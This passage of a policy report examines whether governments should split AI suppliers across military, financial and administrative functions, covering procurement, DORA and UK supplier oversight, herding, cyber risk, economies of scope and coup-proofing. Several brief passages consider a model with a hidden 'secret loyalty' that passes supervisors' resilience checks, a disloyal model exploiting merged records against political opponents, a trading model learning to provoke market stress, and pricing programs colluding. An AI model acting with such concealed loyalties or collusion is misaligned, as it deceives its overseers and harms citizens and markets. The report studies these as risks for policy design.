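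| Palantir | Maven Smart System | Fraud detection for the mortgage company Fannie Mae (2025) | ImmigrationOS for US immigration enforcement (2025) |

All seven companies in the table have had military and administrative customers, and all but xAI have also had a financial one. xAI is only a partial exception, because the Treasury can buy Grok through OneGov. If a strict partition applied to every company, the other six would each have to give up two of their three kinds of customer.

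The same companies serve several functions, but that does not mean one model controls those functions. CME, for example, can run its exchange on Google's cloud without using Gemini in trading. Microsoft and Amazon appear here mainly as cloud providers, and Palantir as an integrator. The four developers matter most if the concern is a secret loyalty in a model's weights, though the cloud contracts may matter more if the concern is an outage.

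Contract records are also a poor guide to how much an agency relies on a model. At $0.47 each, 100 agencies would pay Google $47 in total for a year, whether one employee used Gemini or all of them did. Access figures are only slightly better. OpenAI says more than a million government employees have access to ChatGPT, but this does not show how many use it to decide benefit claims. Anthropic reports that about 500 government organisations use Claude and that use in federal civilian agencies has grown about 20-fold in a year, but use could still be low if it started from a small base.

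Contract records can also miss models that agencies get through other companies, as the military did with Claude. For example, agencies can build their own tools on Claude through Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. A search for Amazon's contracts would also return some that involve no AI model.

Civilian agencies publish yearly inventories of how they use AI, which can reveal more than a contract. The Defense Department does not have to publish one, so nobody outside the government can match its uses of AI with those of civilian agencies. To measure reliance, an agency would have to work out which work would stop if a particular model disappeared, and how long staff would need to resume it without the model.

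### Merged records

Two agencies that use different models can still depend on the same data. In March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14243 against "information silos" (records that one agency keeps from another). Its stated purpose is to find waste, fraud and abuse. The order requires agency heads to give officials designated by the president or by the agencies full and prompt access to unclassified records, and to remove internal rules that obstruct sharing. It also aims to give the federal government access to data from state programmes that receive federal money.

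The order applies only as far as the law allows, and the main legal limit is the Privacy Act of 1974. An agency needs a person's written consent to disclose their record to another agency unless an exception applies. One exception permits disclosure for a "routine use" compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. Each agency writes and publishes its own list of routine uses, so an administration that wants more sharing can press agencies to lengthen their lists. Amendments from 1988 require written agreements for many computer matches between agencies. In most such cases, an agency must also verify a match independently before it cuts off someone's benefits.

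That last rule works much like a second clerk because it requires someone to look beyond the shared record before acting on it. An AI system that acted on every match immediately would remove this check, no matter which developer built it.

The New York Times reported in April 2025 that the Social Security Administration had added more than 6,000 living immigrants to its file of dead people, which banks, employers and benefits offices use. A person in that file can lose a bank account, a job and benefits at about the same time. None of this required AI. If the bank, the employer and the benefits office each used a different developer's model, all three models could still read the same shared entry and classify the person as dead.

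Merged records also increase the information available to a single disloyal model. Even under partition, a benefits office's model that can read tax, health and immigration files could identify a political opponent's sources of income without entering the Treasury's own systems.

Keeping all records apart would also have a drawback. A payments office, for example, needs to know whether a claimant has died. It could often check this through a service that returns only yes or no instead of the whole file. This would limit the data each model receives, but a false entry in the source would still mislead everyone who checked.

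### China and France

In China, one model can spread through all three functions without a central contract, because developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, publish the weights of many of their models for any office to download. In February 2025 Shenzhen's Futian district introduced 70 "digital employees" based on DeepSeek for administrative work, and the Bank of Jiangsu said it was using DeepSeek's models to check contracts and reconcile accounts. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen procurement notices from the Chinese military that year had mentioned DeepSeek and one had mentioned Qwen. These notices show what military units want to buy, so they are weaker evidence of use than the other two cases.

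DeepSeek cannot switch off a model that an office runs from its own copy of the weights, but every copy has the original's blind spots and any secret loyalty. GSA's clause relaxes its requirements about foreign control for models whose developers publish their data and code as well as their weights, but not for models with only published weights.

France worries more about dependence on American companies, and has responded partly by supporting a French developer, Mistral. The bank BNP Paribas signed an agreement to use Mistral's models in 2024. In November 2025, the French and German governments announced plans to develop AI for public administration with Mistral and the German software company SAP. The French armed forces ministry announced an agreement with Mistral in January 2026. France now has a supplier that a foreign government cannot easily cut off, but the same developer works in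 all three functions.

The European Union also tries to make it easier to change suppliers. Its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers move to a competitor, normally within 30 days after a notice period of at most two months. From January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching. Like the American memos, the law does not stop one supplier from serving an army, a bank and a tax office at the same time.

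## How do financial supervisors limit dependence on shared AI suppliers?

Thousands of banks, insurers and funds each choose their own technology suppliers, and even if each choice is sensible, the sector may end up relying on a handful of companies. Financial supervisors, the public bodies that check whether financial firms are sound, therefore oversee some suppliers directly. Of the three functions, finance has the most developed rules on shared suppliers, but neither the EU nor the UK caps how much of the financial sector one supplier may serve.

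### How the EU designates a supplier

Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on technology failures, has required each financial firm to keep a register of its technology contracts. If a service supports a critical function, such as payments, the register must also name the main subcontractors behind it. A bank that used Claude in its payments through Amazon's cloud should therefore list Anthropic as well as Amazon.

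The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, use these registers to decide which suppliers are critical. *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party service providers* (2025), a notice from Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, describes the process. The authorities collect the registers, assess the suppliers with national supervisors, and notify those they consider critical. These suppliers can object before the final decision.

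Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), a law firm summary, lists four criteria for assessing suppliers. They are roughly how much a supplier's failure would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are, whether they use it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. The size of its contracts matters less. This is useful for AI because a cheap model can support an essential service.

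One of the three authorities becomes the supplier's lead overseer. It can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes. If the supplier does not cooperate, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. A hypothetical developer with annual revenue of €36.5 billion averages €100 million a day, so it could be fined up to €1 million a day.

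The overseer cannot fine a supplier for rejecting a recommendation, but it can make the refusal public. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to stop using the service temporarily or end their contracts. That threat is credible only if the banks can switch to another supplier. Before firms sign a contract for a critical function, DORA requires them to consider whether they could replace the supplier. It also requires them to have a plan for leaving. Its preamble rejects rigid caps on the use of one supplier because they might hinder business and restrict freedom of contract.

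### The British version

In the UK, the Treasury, usually on the regulators' advice, designates suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* explains that the Treasury also tells each supplier which of its services are "material", because more detailed rules apply to those.

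| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | Three European Supervisory Authorities | The Treasury |
| First designations | 19 companies, November 2025 | Four companies, July 2026 |
| Who oversees | One of the three authorities, as lead overseer | The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), jointly |
| Main powers | Demand information, inspect, recommend changes | Gather information, assess resilience, make and enforce rules |
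| OpenAI or Anthropic designated | No | No |

The four companies Britain has designated as critical third parties are subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The EU's list, ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025), also includes subsidiaries of all four, alongside IBM, SAP, Bloomberg and others.

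Several companies on the lists train their own AI models. But the authorities designated Google's European cloud subsidiary, for example, because of the services it sells to financial firms. An overseer who inspects the subsidiary may learn a great deal about how it supplies Gemini to banks but very little about how Google trained the model.

*Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that some risk managers worry regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, even where the list includes EU subsidiaries. DORA tries to address this by requiring a critical supplier from outside the EU to set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months if financial firms are to keep using it. Inspectors can visit the subsidiary's office, but the parent will usually still make the decisions about training a model.

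OpenAI and Anthropic may join the EU's list. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialised AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said AI companies had shown interest in joining the framework. A developer might welcome designation if it made cautious banks more willing to buy its models.

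### How much banks share

Supervisors have little data on how far banks rely on the same models. Some of the clearest figures come from *Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services* (2024), a Bank of England and FCA survey in which 75% of firms said they already used AI. The top three cloud suppliers made up 73% of all cloud suppliers that firms reported. The equivalent share was 44% for model suppliers and 33% for data suppliers.

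Models were therefore less concentrated than the cloud services many of them ran on, so a bank that bought a second model might still have depended on the same data centre. These figures count the suppliers that firms reported but don't measure how much work would stop without them. They also predate most banks' use of AI agents.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities across the largest economies, had warned about the problem the same year. Altiorem's summary of the warning, *The financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, lists dependence on outside suppliers, markets moving together and cyberattacks among the main risks. In a follow-up report in October 2025, the FSB found that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked comparable data. Without such data, supervisors will struggle to measure concentration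 and set a sensible limit on it.

By November 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) was giving firms more specific advice, recommending that they map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and plan fallbacks across several suppliers and regions, as Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA* reports. This advice calls for diversification within finance, of data centres as well as developers.

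### Selling together

A shared model can also cause trouble when it is working normally. If many funds use similar models, the models may process news in the same way and produce recommendations to sell at the same time. Supervisors call this herding, even if the funds aren't copying each other. In an article for the ECB, *The rise of artificial intelligence*, Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) warned that widespread use of AI could increase herding.

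Suppose ten funds hold the same bond, and each fund that sells lowers the price by 0.5%. A rumour spreads that the borrower may miss a payment. If all ten funds use the same model and it recommends selling, the price falls by about 5%. The model also recommends selling after any fall of more than 4%, so all ten sell again and the price drops by roughly another 5%. The funds' own sales caused the second round of selling, since there was no further news about the borrower. If the funds had used different models and only three had recommended selling, the price would have fallen by 1.5% and the selling would have stopped there.

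This can matter even when the models are not identical. If *n* firms' trades each typically swing by σ, and any two firms' trades have correlation ρ, their combined trades typically swing by σ√(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)ρ). For 100 firms whose trades each typically swing by €1 million, the combined swing is about €10 million if they trade independently, because most of the buying and selling cancels out. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to about €33 million, and a correlation of 1 raises it to €100 million.

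In its April 2025 paper *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, the Bank of England raised the concern that if many banks make lending decisions with models that share a weakness, they may all underestimate the same risk for years, much as banks mispriced mortgage debt before 2008. The Bank also raised the possibility that a trading model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, without anyone intending it. This would be a different problem from the collusion that pricing programs have learned in simulations.

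### Faster crises or calmer markets

In *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024), the economists Jón Daníelsson and Andreas Uthemann expect AI to make crises that once took days or weeks unfold within minutes or hours. In ordinary times a bank tries to make profits, but in a crisis it tries to survive. It then has to decide whether to keep lending and trading or to pull its money out before others do. Staying is usually better if it expects the others to stay, but if it expects them to run, it should run first. AI systems can work through this choice very quickly.

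The same speed can help. If the AI systems predict that the other banks will stay, they may absorb a shock that would have frightened human traders. Daníelsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to reduce small fluctuations but make rare, severe crises worse. They want central banks to build their own AI systems and to prepare emergency lending that starts automatically, because a committee could not meet in time.

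Some experimental evidence supports the more hopeful view. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee used language models to repeat a laboratory experiment on herding previously run with people. Each trader received a private clue about an asset's value and could see what earlier traders had done. The models relied more on their own clues than people did and herded less. However, explicit instructions to maximise profit could lead them to herd.

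This experiment tests whether models copy other traders. The ten funds in the bond example instead all drew the same conclusion from the same rumour. A model that doesn't copy other traders gives no protection against this if every fund uses it.

Funds that use the same model may still trade differently because they have different goals. A pension fund that will hold a bond for 20 years might buy when a hedge fund with borrowed money has to sell. This probably prevents the extreme case in which everyone sells, but it does not remove the common weakness. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026) warned that institutions that use AI for different purposes may still face common risks if they rely on the same technology, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

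There is a sound argument that shared AI models can cause herding, but nobody yet has good evidence of how large the effect is in real markets. Using models from several developers should reduce herding somewhat, though less than one might expect from the number of developers, because their models often make the same errors.

### Models that find software flaws

In 2026 supervisors' attention shifted to cyberattacks. Anthropic's Mythos and a cyber version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find unknown flaws in widely used software and work out how to exploit them. *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), a note from the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, cites a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The board estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Models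 from late 2025 completed 34% of the steps on average, and the newest models could complete all of them.

These models also make patching riskier. When a software company publishes a patch, an attacker can use a model to compare the new code with the old, find the flaw and attack any bank that has not yet installed the patch. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) expects the time available for patching to shrink from weeks to hours. But a bank that rushes may install a faulty update, like the one CrowdStrike's customers received automatically in 2024. The Bank of England warned that hurried changes could cause disruption in its mid-2026 stability report, quoted in PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System*.

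Using several AI developers gives a bank little protection against hackers who use AI, because the attacker chooses the model and two banks with different AI suppliers may still run the same operating system. In October, CrowdStrike said that someone who had hacked South Korean banks had probably combined a Chinese-developed AI agent with Anthropic's Claude Code (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount*).

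The ESRB raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June (ESRB, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system*, 2026). The ECB gave large euro-area banks until 31 October to submit plans for dealing with cyberattacks. It told them to protect internet-connected systems first, including software from outside suppliers (Cyprus Mail, *CBC urges stronger cyber resilience amid AI risks*, 2026). In December, Clancy's *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (2026) reported calls for the authorities to act against large technology companies that patch their products poorly.

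Banks also want these models for defence but cannot count on access. Some EU institutions gained access to Mythos in 2026, but by July Anthropic had suspended its latest models for all customers, citing US export controls that allowed access only for US nationals. A European bank with OpenAI as its backup would have had a second developer under the same government, so these banks have to diversify across countries as well as companies. The ESRB names only one prominent developer headquartered in the EU, Mistral.

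### The American approach

US regulators mostly supervise AI one bank at a time. A guide for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, ranks AI systems by the harm their failure could cause (OCC, 2026). A simple program that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This is a sensible way to judge a single system, but the guide does not treat AI as a separate category of risk or require a bank to add up its AI risks. An examiner could therefore accept the same model in lending, payments and fraud detection without anyone assessing the combined risk.

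The agency used AI to help prepare the guide, and a person reviewed and approved it. Examiners who use the same model as the banks they examine could miss the same faults.

Anand and colleagues report that regulators are also asking banks whether they use Chinese technology and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. In September 2026, regulators proposed closer oversight of "core providers", the companies that run banks' basic account systems, after complaining that some of these companies tell banks too little (Campbell, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, 2026). The proposal could become a precedent for AI developers, but it does not cover them merely because a bank uses their models.

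### What carries over to the other functions

The register is probably the most useful part for an army or a benefits office. A register that named the model behind each critical task would have shown the Pentagon's reliance on Claude, which would not have appeared in a list of direct contractors. An army would have to keep much of its register secret, but an official with security clearance could still compare it with the registers of civilian agencies.

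The enforcement is harder to copy in defence. A financial supervisor is separate from the banks that buy the technology, and many supervisors have some independence from ministers. A defence department that oversaw its own AI suppliers would be judging its own purchases, and would have a motive to accept a risky supplier if the alternative was losing a weapon or an intelligence tool.

Financial supervisors cannot fill this gap, because their authority covers only the financial sector. The companies behind the four British designations, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, are the same four that compete for orders under the Pentagon's main cloud contract. British regulators oversee only these companies' services to finance, not "firms' wider operations", according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. If one of the four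 supplied a bank, an army and a tax office from the same data centre, the regulators could examine its service to the bank but would have no mandate to assess what the state would lose if all three services stopped together.

Kerbl (2025) compared five reports on AI and financial stability and found that they focused on the use of AI within finance, with limited coverage of effects that originate outside it. The ECB takes a broader view in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), warning that private firms and public authorities both rely heavily on a small group of suppliers. However, the ECB supervises banks and cannot require a ministry to use a different model.

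The EU and UK regimes also focus mainly on keeping services running. An inspector can check whether a supplier could restore a model after an outage or a cyberattack. A model with a secret loyalty could pass that check, because it would be available whenever the bank needed it.

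## Why does the market push towards one general system?

A bank or ministry that picks the same AI supplier as others like it usually has good reasons. A developer can adapt one model to many jobs for far less than it would cost to build a model for each, and a model that has already passed security checks is easier to buy than a new one. Most of these reasons favour general-purpose models, whoever makes them. A plan to separate AI systems has to overcome only the few that favour buying everything from one developer.

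### One training run or three

Economies of scope are savings from producing several things together rather than separately. The usual condition, which goes back to the economists Panzar and Willig (1981), in *Economies of scope*, is

C(x, y) < C(x, 0) + C(0, y).

The left side is one firm's cost of producing an amount x of one product and y of another. The right side is the cost of producing each alone. The saving usually comes from an input that both products can share, and in AI that input is the trained model.

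*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) splits a model's cost into a large sum for the initial training, a much smaller sum for adapting it to each area of work, and a low cost per use. Suppose that training costs $1,000 million and adapting the model to one function of government costs $20 million. These figures are invented and leave out the cost of use. One model adapted for both the army and the tax office costs $1,040 million, while two separately trained models cost $2,040 million, so the condition holds. The table adds the treasury as a third function and then changes the costs.

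| Case ($ million) | Training | Adaptation, per function | One shared model | Three separately trained models | Saving from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly training, cheap adaptation | 1,000 | 20 | 1,060 | 3,060 | 65% |
| Cheap training | 10 | 20 | 70 | 90 | 22% |
| Costly training, dear adaptation | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 33% |

Sharing one system always saves the cost of two training runs, which is only $20 million when training is cheap. When adaptation is expensive, sharing still saves $2 billion, but that is a smaller share of the total cost.

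Sharing can also be more expensive. If each function needed only a smaller, specialised model costing $300 million, three of them would cost $900 million, less than the $1,060 million for the shared model. In the first case in the table, sharing is cheaper only if each specialised model costs more than about $353 million, which is the cost of one adaptation plus a third of the cost of training the shared model. If adaptation is expensive, the threshold rises to about $1,333 million.

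As with Barnett's prices, however, a government would not save the $2,000 million by using a single developer, because each developer spreads its training costs over all its customers. Suppose each developer has 1,000 customers who share those costs equally, and counts each government function as one customer. The government then pays $1 million towards training and $20 million for adaptation for each function. For three functions it pays $63 million, whether it buys from one developer or three.

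Separating AI systems by function becomes expensive if it also limits which private customers a developer can serve. A developer that could sell only to ten military customers would have to charge each of them $100 million to recover a training cost of $1 billion, and few developers would want that business. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That spending includes more than training, but the Pentagon's 2025 award of up to $200 million would cover less than two days of it. A developer that had to choose between selling to the Pentagon and selling to banks would probably choose banks.

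### The monopoly that has not arrived

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the market for the most advanced models to tend towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve a market more cheaply than several. They reasoned that companies training large models for the same tasks duplicate each other's costs, so a single producer would be most efficient, though it would also have great power over its customers. They expected strong competition only among models behind the frontier.

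At the end of 2023, OpenAI was well ahead. ChatGPT and Microsoft's products, which ran on OpenAI's models, had 69% of the generative AI market. But when Korinek and Vipra revised their paper in November 2024, they described the competition as fierce. By then, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. The number of developers offering the best-performing model at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and a model typically kept that position for only a few months.

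Usage can be fairly spread out too. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. US authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, the index was about 1,150 in July 2026, the same as for eight or nine firms of equal size. However, this doesn't show that governments spread their work over many developers. People who use OpenRouter have chosen a service that makes switching easy, and Chinese developers accounted for about 66% of its traffic, which is plainly not how US agencies buy.

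The supply of chips is much more concentrated. Akimitsu reports that one firm supplies about 86% of the specialised chips for AI and one firm does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins their parts together. A government that used three developers would probably still depend on both firms.

The OECD expects the risks to competition to grow because a few companies control the chips, cloud services and data that developers need. Large companies may also get the most capable models first. The monopoly that Vipra and Korinek described could therefore still emerge if one developer gained a lead that others could not afford to close. For now, economies of scope have produced several general models, which is enough for different functions to use models from different developers.

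### General and specialised models

A specialised model is an alternative to a general one only if it does the work well enough, and early specialised models fell behind general ones. In 2023 the financial-data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT on a mixture of financial and general text, but GPT-4 soon beat it on several standard tests of financial language. In the same year Microsoft researchers used careful prompting to get GPT-4 to outscore Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model, on exam questions, though all of these models are now long out of date.

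Specialised models did better in a later defence test. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) took gpt-oss-20b, a small model whose weights OpenAI had published, and trained it further on 1.6 million questions and answers drawn from military documents. They compared the result with GPT-5, then one of the best general models, on four sets of questions covering infantry work, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. Each model answered every set at three levels of reasoning effort, which made twelve comparisons. The small model was significantly better in three, significantly worse in two and tied in seven.

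Models that tie on these tests may still differ substantially. On the 142-question cyber set, the small model made about 39% more errors than GPT-5 at medium effort, but the set was too small to rule out chance. The company that makes EdgeRunner also wrote the tests and keeps them secret, and another AI model marked the answers. The questions mostly test knowledge of official doctrine, which extra training can supply. The results are weak evidence of how well a model would handle long tasks such as planning a campaign, or approve loans and decide tax cases.

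The small model's clearest advantage is that it runs on a laptop without a network, so it keeps working when an enemy cuts the connection. It also avoids cloud charges, which FitzGerald and colleagues estimated at $6,273 a year for a user who gave 25 multi-step tasks to GPT-5 every working day.

An army that uses EdgeRunner, a specialised model, still depends on the developers of general models. EdgeRunner was adapted from an OpenAI model, so it could share blind spots with the ChatGPT that a tax office uses. It is evidence that general models can be adapted to specialised work, which is why economies of scope are so large.

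### Context, approvals, discounts and data

Other advantages of a single system come from how organisations buy and use it.

| Advantage | What the customer gains | Does it need one developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared context | An assistant that already has the earlier files and messages | No, if the customer stores them itself |
| Security approval | A model that staff can use at once | No, but it favours developers already approved |
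| Bundled discounts | A lower price for several products together | Usually |
| Data from use | A model that improves with the customer's own work | Partly, since the most popular model gets the most data |

Context is the text a model receives along with a request. If a procurement officer asks why a delivery of tents is late, an assistant that drafted the contract and has the supplier's emails can answer at once, while a new one needs somebody to find the documents. But another developer's model could also read this stored text, so it ties the office to one developer only if it is kept in that developer's product and the office cannot export it.

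Security approval gives existing suppliers an advantage that is harder to remove. Anthropic's vetting for secret work took 18 months, and an agency that needs a model this year has to choose from suppliers that are already approved. A government that separated its systems by assigning the tax office to a new supplier would have to wait for that supplier's approval or weaken the checks. The OECD adds that worries about cyberattacks could make switching suppliers costlier and lead customers to buy AI and security products together, which would favour the largest companies.

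Bundling saves customers the trouble of searching for each product and fitting it to the others. Vipra and Korinek point out that it also makes it harder for a new company to compete, because it may have to offer the whole package. If an agency already pays for office software that includes an AI assistant, a rival's assistant has to be good enough to justify paying for a second one. A large customer can resist this, as the General Services Administration did by negotiating separate discounts with several developers.

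Developers can train their models on conversations with customers. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek thought the advantage from this data was minor compared with the savings from sharing a training run, though the OECD still lists it among the risks in 2026. The advantage should be weaker in the US government than elsewhere, because the federal government limits training on agencies' data. A developer could still train on its other customers' conversations and sell the improved model for all three functions.

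### The fear of falling behind

A government or company might want to keep its AI systems separate but fear losing to a rival that combines its own. This argument for integration has the weakest support, although generals may find it the most persuasive.

Suppose two rival states each choose between separate and integrated systems, and score the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If both stay separate, each scores 3. If both integrate, each scores 2, because both now risk losing everything to one fault. A state that integrates alone gains an advantage and scores 4, while its rival scores 1. Whatever its rival does, each state scores higher by integrating, so both integrate and score 2 when they could have scored 3.

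The result depends on how much a state gains by integrating its AI systems when its rival does not. If the integrated system sometimes failed everywhere at once, lowering the state's score to 2.5, the state would do better to keep its systems separate as long as its rival did. Two states that trusted each other could then both keep their systems separate. No published study seems to have measured this gain for real governments, so the claim that rivalry makes separation impossible is untested.

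The gain probably also depends on which systems a state joins together. Linking intelligence, targeting and supplies could help an army act faster than its enemy, and partition allows this because all three fall within the military function. Rivalry gives a state little reason to link military systems to ones like housing benefit, because that would not help the army act faster. The military case for linking the army's systems to the treasury's is stronger, because a long war depends on money, but that work is less urgent than targeting.

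Rivalry can also be a reason to use several developers. As the Pentagon argued, an army that always wants the best model has to be able to switch from one developer to another.

The evidence is somewhat better for companies that develop AI. Vipra and Korinek report that after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google stopped publishing its AI research freely and began to publish only after turning the work into products. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) attributes a rush to market to the belief that the winner will take everything, but it relies on other organisations' arguments and does not measure the effect. It proposes using many specialised models, with a system that directs each request to the right one. That would let smaller developers compete, though whoever ran the directing system would have some control over every function it served.

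Rivalry among customers is harder to document. A bank that used one model for lending, payments and fraud detection might cut its costs and take business from a bank that had to connect three separate models. The OECD thinks large productivity gains will probably require companies to build AI into their core processes, but it does not find that all the AI has to come from one developer.

### Falling prices

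The price of a given level of AI ability is falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a doctoral-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, and two years later it has slowed to about fivefold a year.

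Customers do not necessarily pay less when token prices fall. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked suppliers' posted prices for 3,208 models and found that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved in a year. The cost of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps, use more tokens. If the price of a token halves but the model uses twice as many tokens on each benefit claim, the benefits office pays the same per claim.

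Roodman and Bye ask how much it costs to match an older result by the cheapest route. This question is more useful for an office whose work does not get harder. If last year's best model could sort benefit letters well enough, many developers can probably offer a model that does so now, and the office can afford to use a different one from the army's. An army that always wants the best model gains much less when the price of matching older results falls.

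Cheaper AI can also come from the same developer. The economist Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because those companies' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. The benefits office might respond to lower prices by switching to its current developer's smallest model.

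### Open weights as substitutes

Governments can also download open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's, and run them themselves. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) assessed how well these models substitute for closed ones by looking for the date when a public closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a general index.

| Model | Developer's country | Lag on 3 December 2026 |
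|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 177 days |

The real gap may be larger, since developers may have better models they have not released. It is also wider for some kinds of work, such as cyber tasks, where open-weight models were six to seven months behind in October 2026 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). That lag could matter a great deal to an army defending its networks but very little to a pensions office answering letters.

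Other comparisons also put open models close behind closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) placed the best open model three points behind the closed leader in September, at 60% of the price, though Mozilla has long campaigned for open software. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, the analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that two recent Chinese models could do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's growth. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models for a single consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, so even a small office could run a useful model.

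Open weights solve only part of the problem for a government that wants separate developers. The US military is unlikely to rely on Kimi, which leaves it with Ergo and a lag of about six months. Amazon already serves all three functions through its cloud, so strict separation might exclude Ergo from two of them.

Standard interfaces make any substitute model easier to use. When models accept requests in a common format, a program can send the same question to a different model after a small change. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, similarly standardises how models connect to an organisation's files and tools. These standards save an agency from rebuilding its software, but it still has to test whether the new model makes acceptable decisions.

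*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that general models are becoming a commodity, so lasting profits will come from elsewhere. This is largely a forecast, and Anthropic's spending suggests that at least one developer expects otherwise. If the forecast is right, governments will be able to replace developers more easily but may depend more on integrators such as Palantir.

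## What does separation cost in efficiency and coordination?

Falling prices make it easier to pay for several AI systems, but separate systems also have to exchange information and pass security checks, and some functions may have to use a weaker model. No government is known to have tried separating its AI systems this way, so nobody has directly measured how much efficiency and coordination would suffer. The nearest evidence comes from armies that rulers divided to prevent coups, investigators who kept their files separate, and experiments in which several AI agents shared a task.

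### Divided armies

Rulers who fear a coup often build up a second armed force, such as a presidential guard or a militarised police, outside the army's chain of command. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. It is closer to diversification within the military function than to partition, because both forces do military work.

The political scientist Erica De Bruin (2021) says in *6+1 Questions* that she catalogued the security forces of 110 countries across a fifty-year period, using more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and news reports. Her article *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) combines cross-national data with case studies of sixteen coup attempts, and finds that coups succeed less often against rulers who counterbalance. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of her later book, reports that twelve of the sixteen attempts failed, mostly because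 of resistance and less because the plotters struggled to coordinate several forces. Members of a presidential guard have a reason to resist a coup because they expect a new regime to disband them.

AI systems have no reason of their own to resist a coup. Weapons from a second developer would resist one only if someone ordered them to or if their developer had trained them to refuse to take part. A government could therefore accept the inefficiency and weaker coordination of a divided army without getting its main benefit, protection against coups.

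Dividing an army can also be dangerous. De Bruin found that a coup attempt is more likely in the year after a ruler creates a new force, and that a coup is more likely to grow into a civil war where an armed counterweight to the army exists. New militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. De Bruin cannot rule out that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup.

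Other studies disagree with hers. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, which covers the world from 1961 to 2000, found that counterbalancing deters coup attempts. Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, mention another study that found no such protection against attempts or successful coups.

An army that buys software from a second company creates no new force and gives its officers little reason to revolt. But a fleet of armed drones under its own commander, outside the army, would be a counterweight in De Bruin's sense, and the officers it displaced might well resent it.

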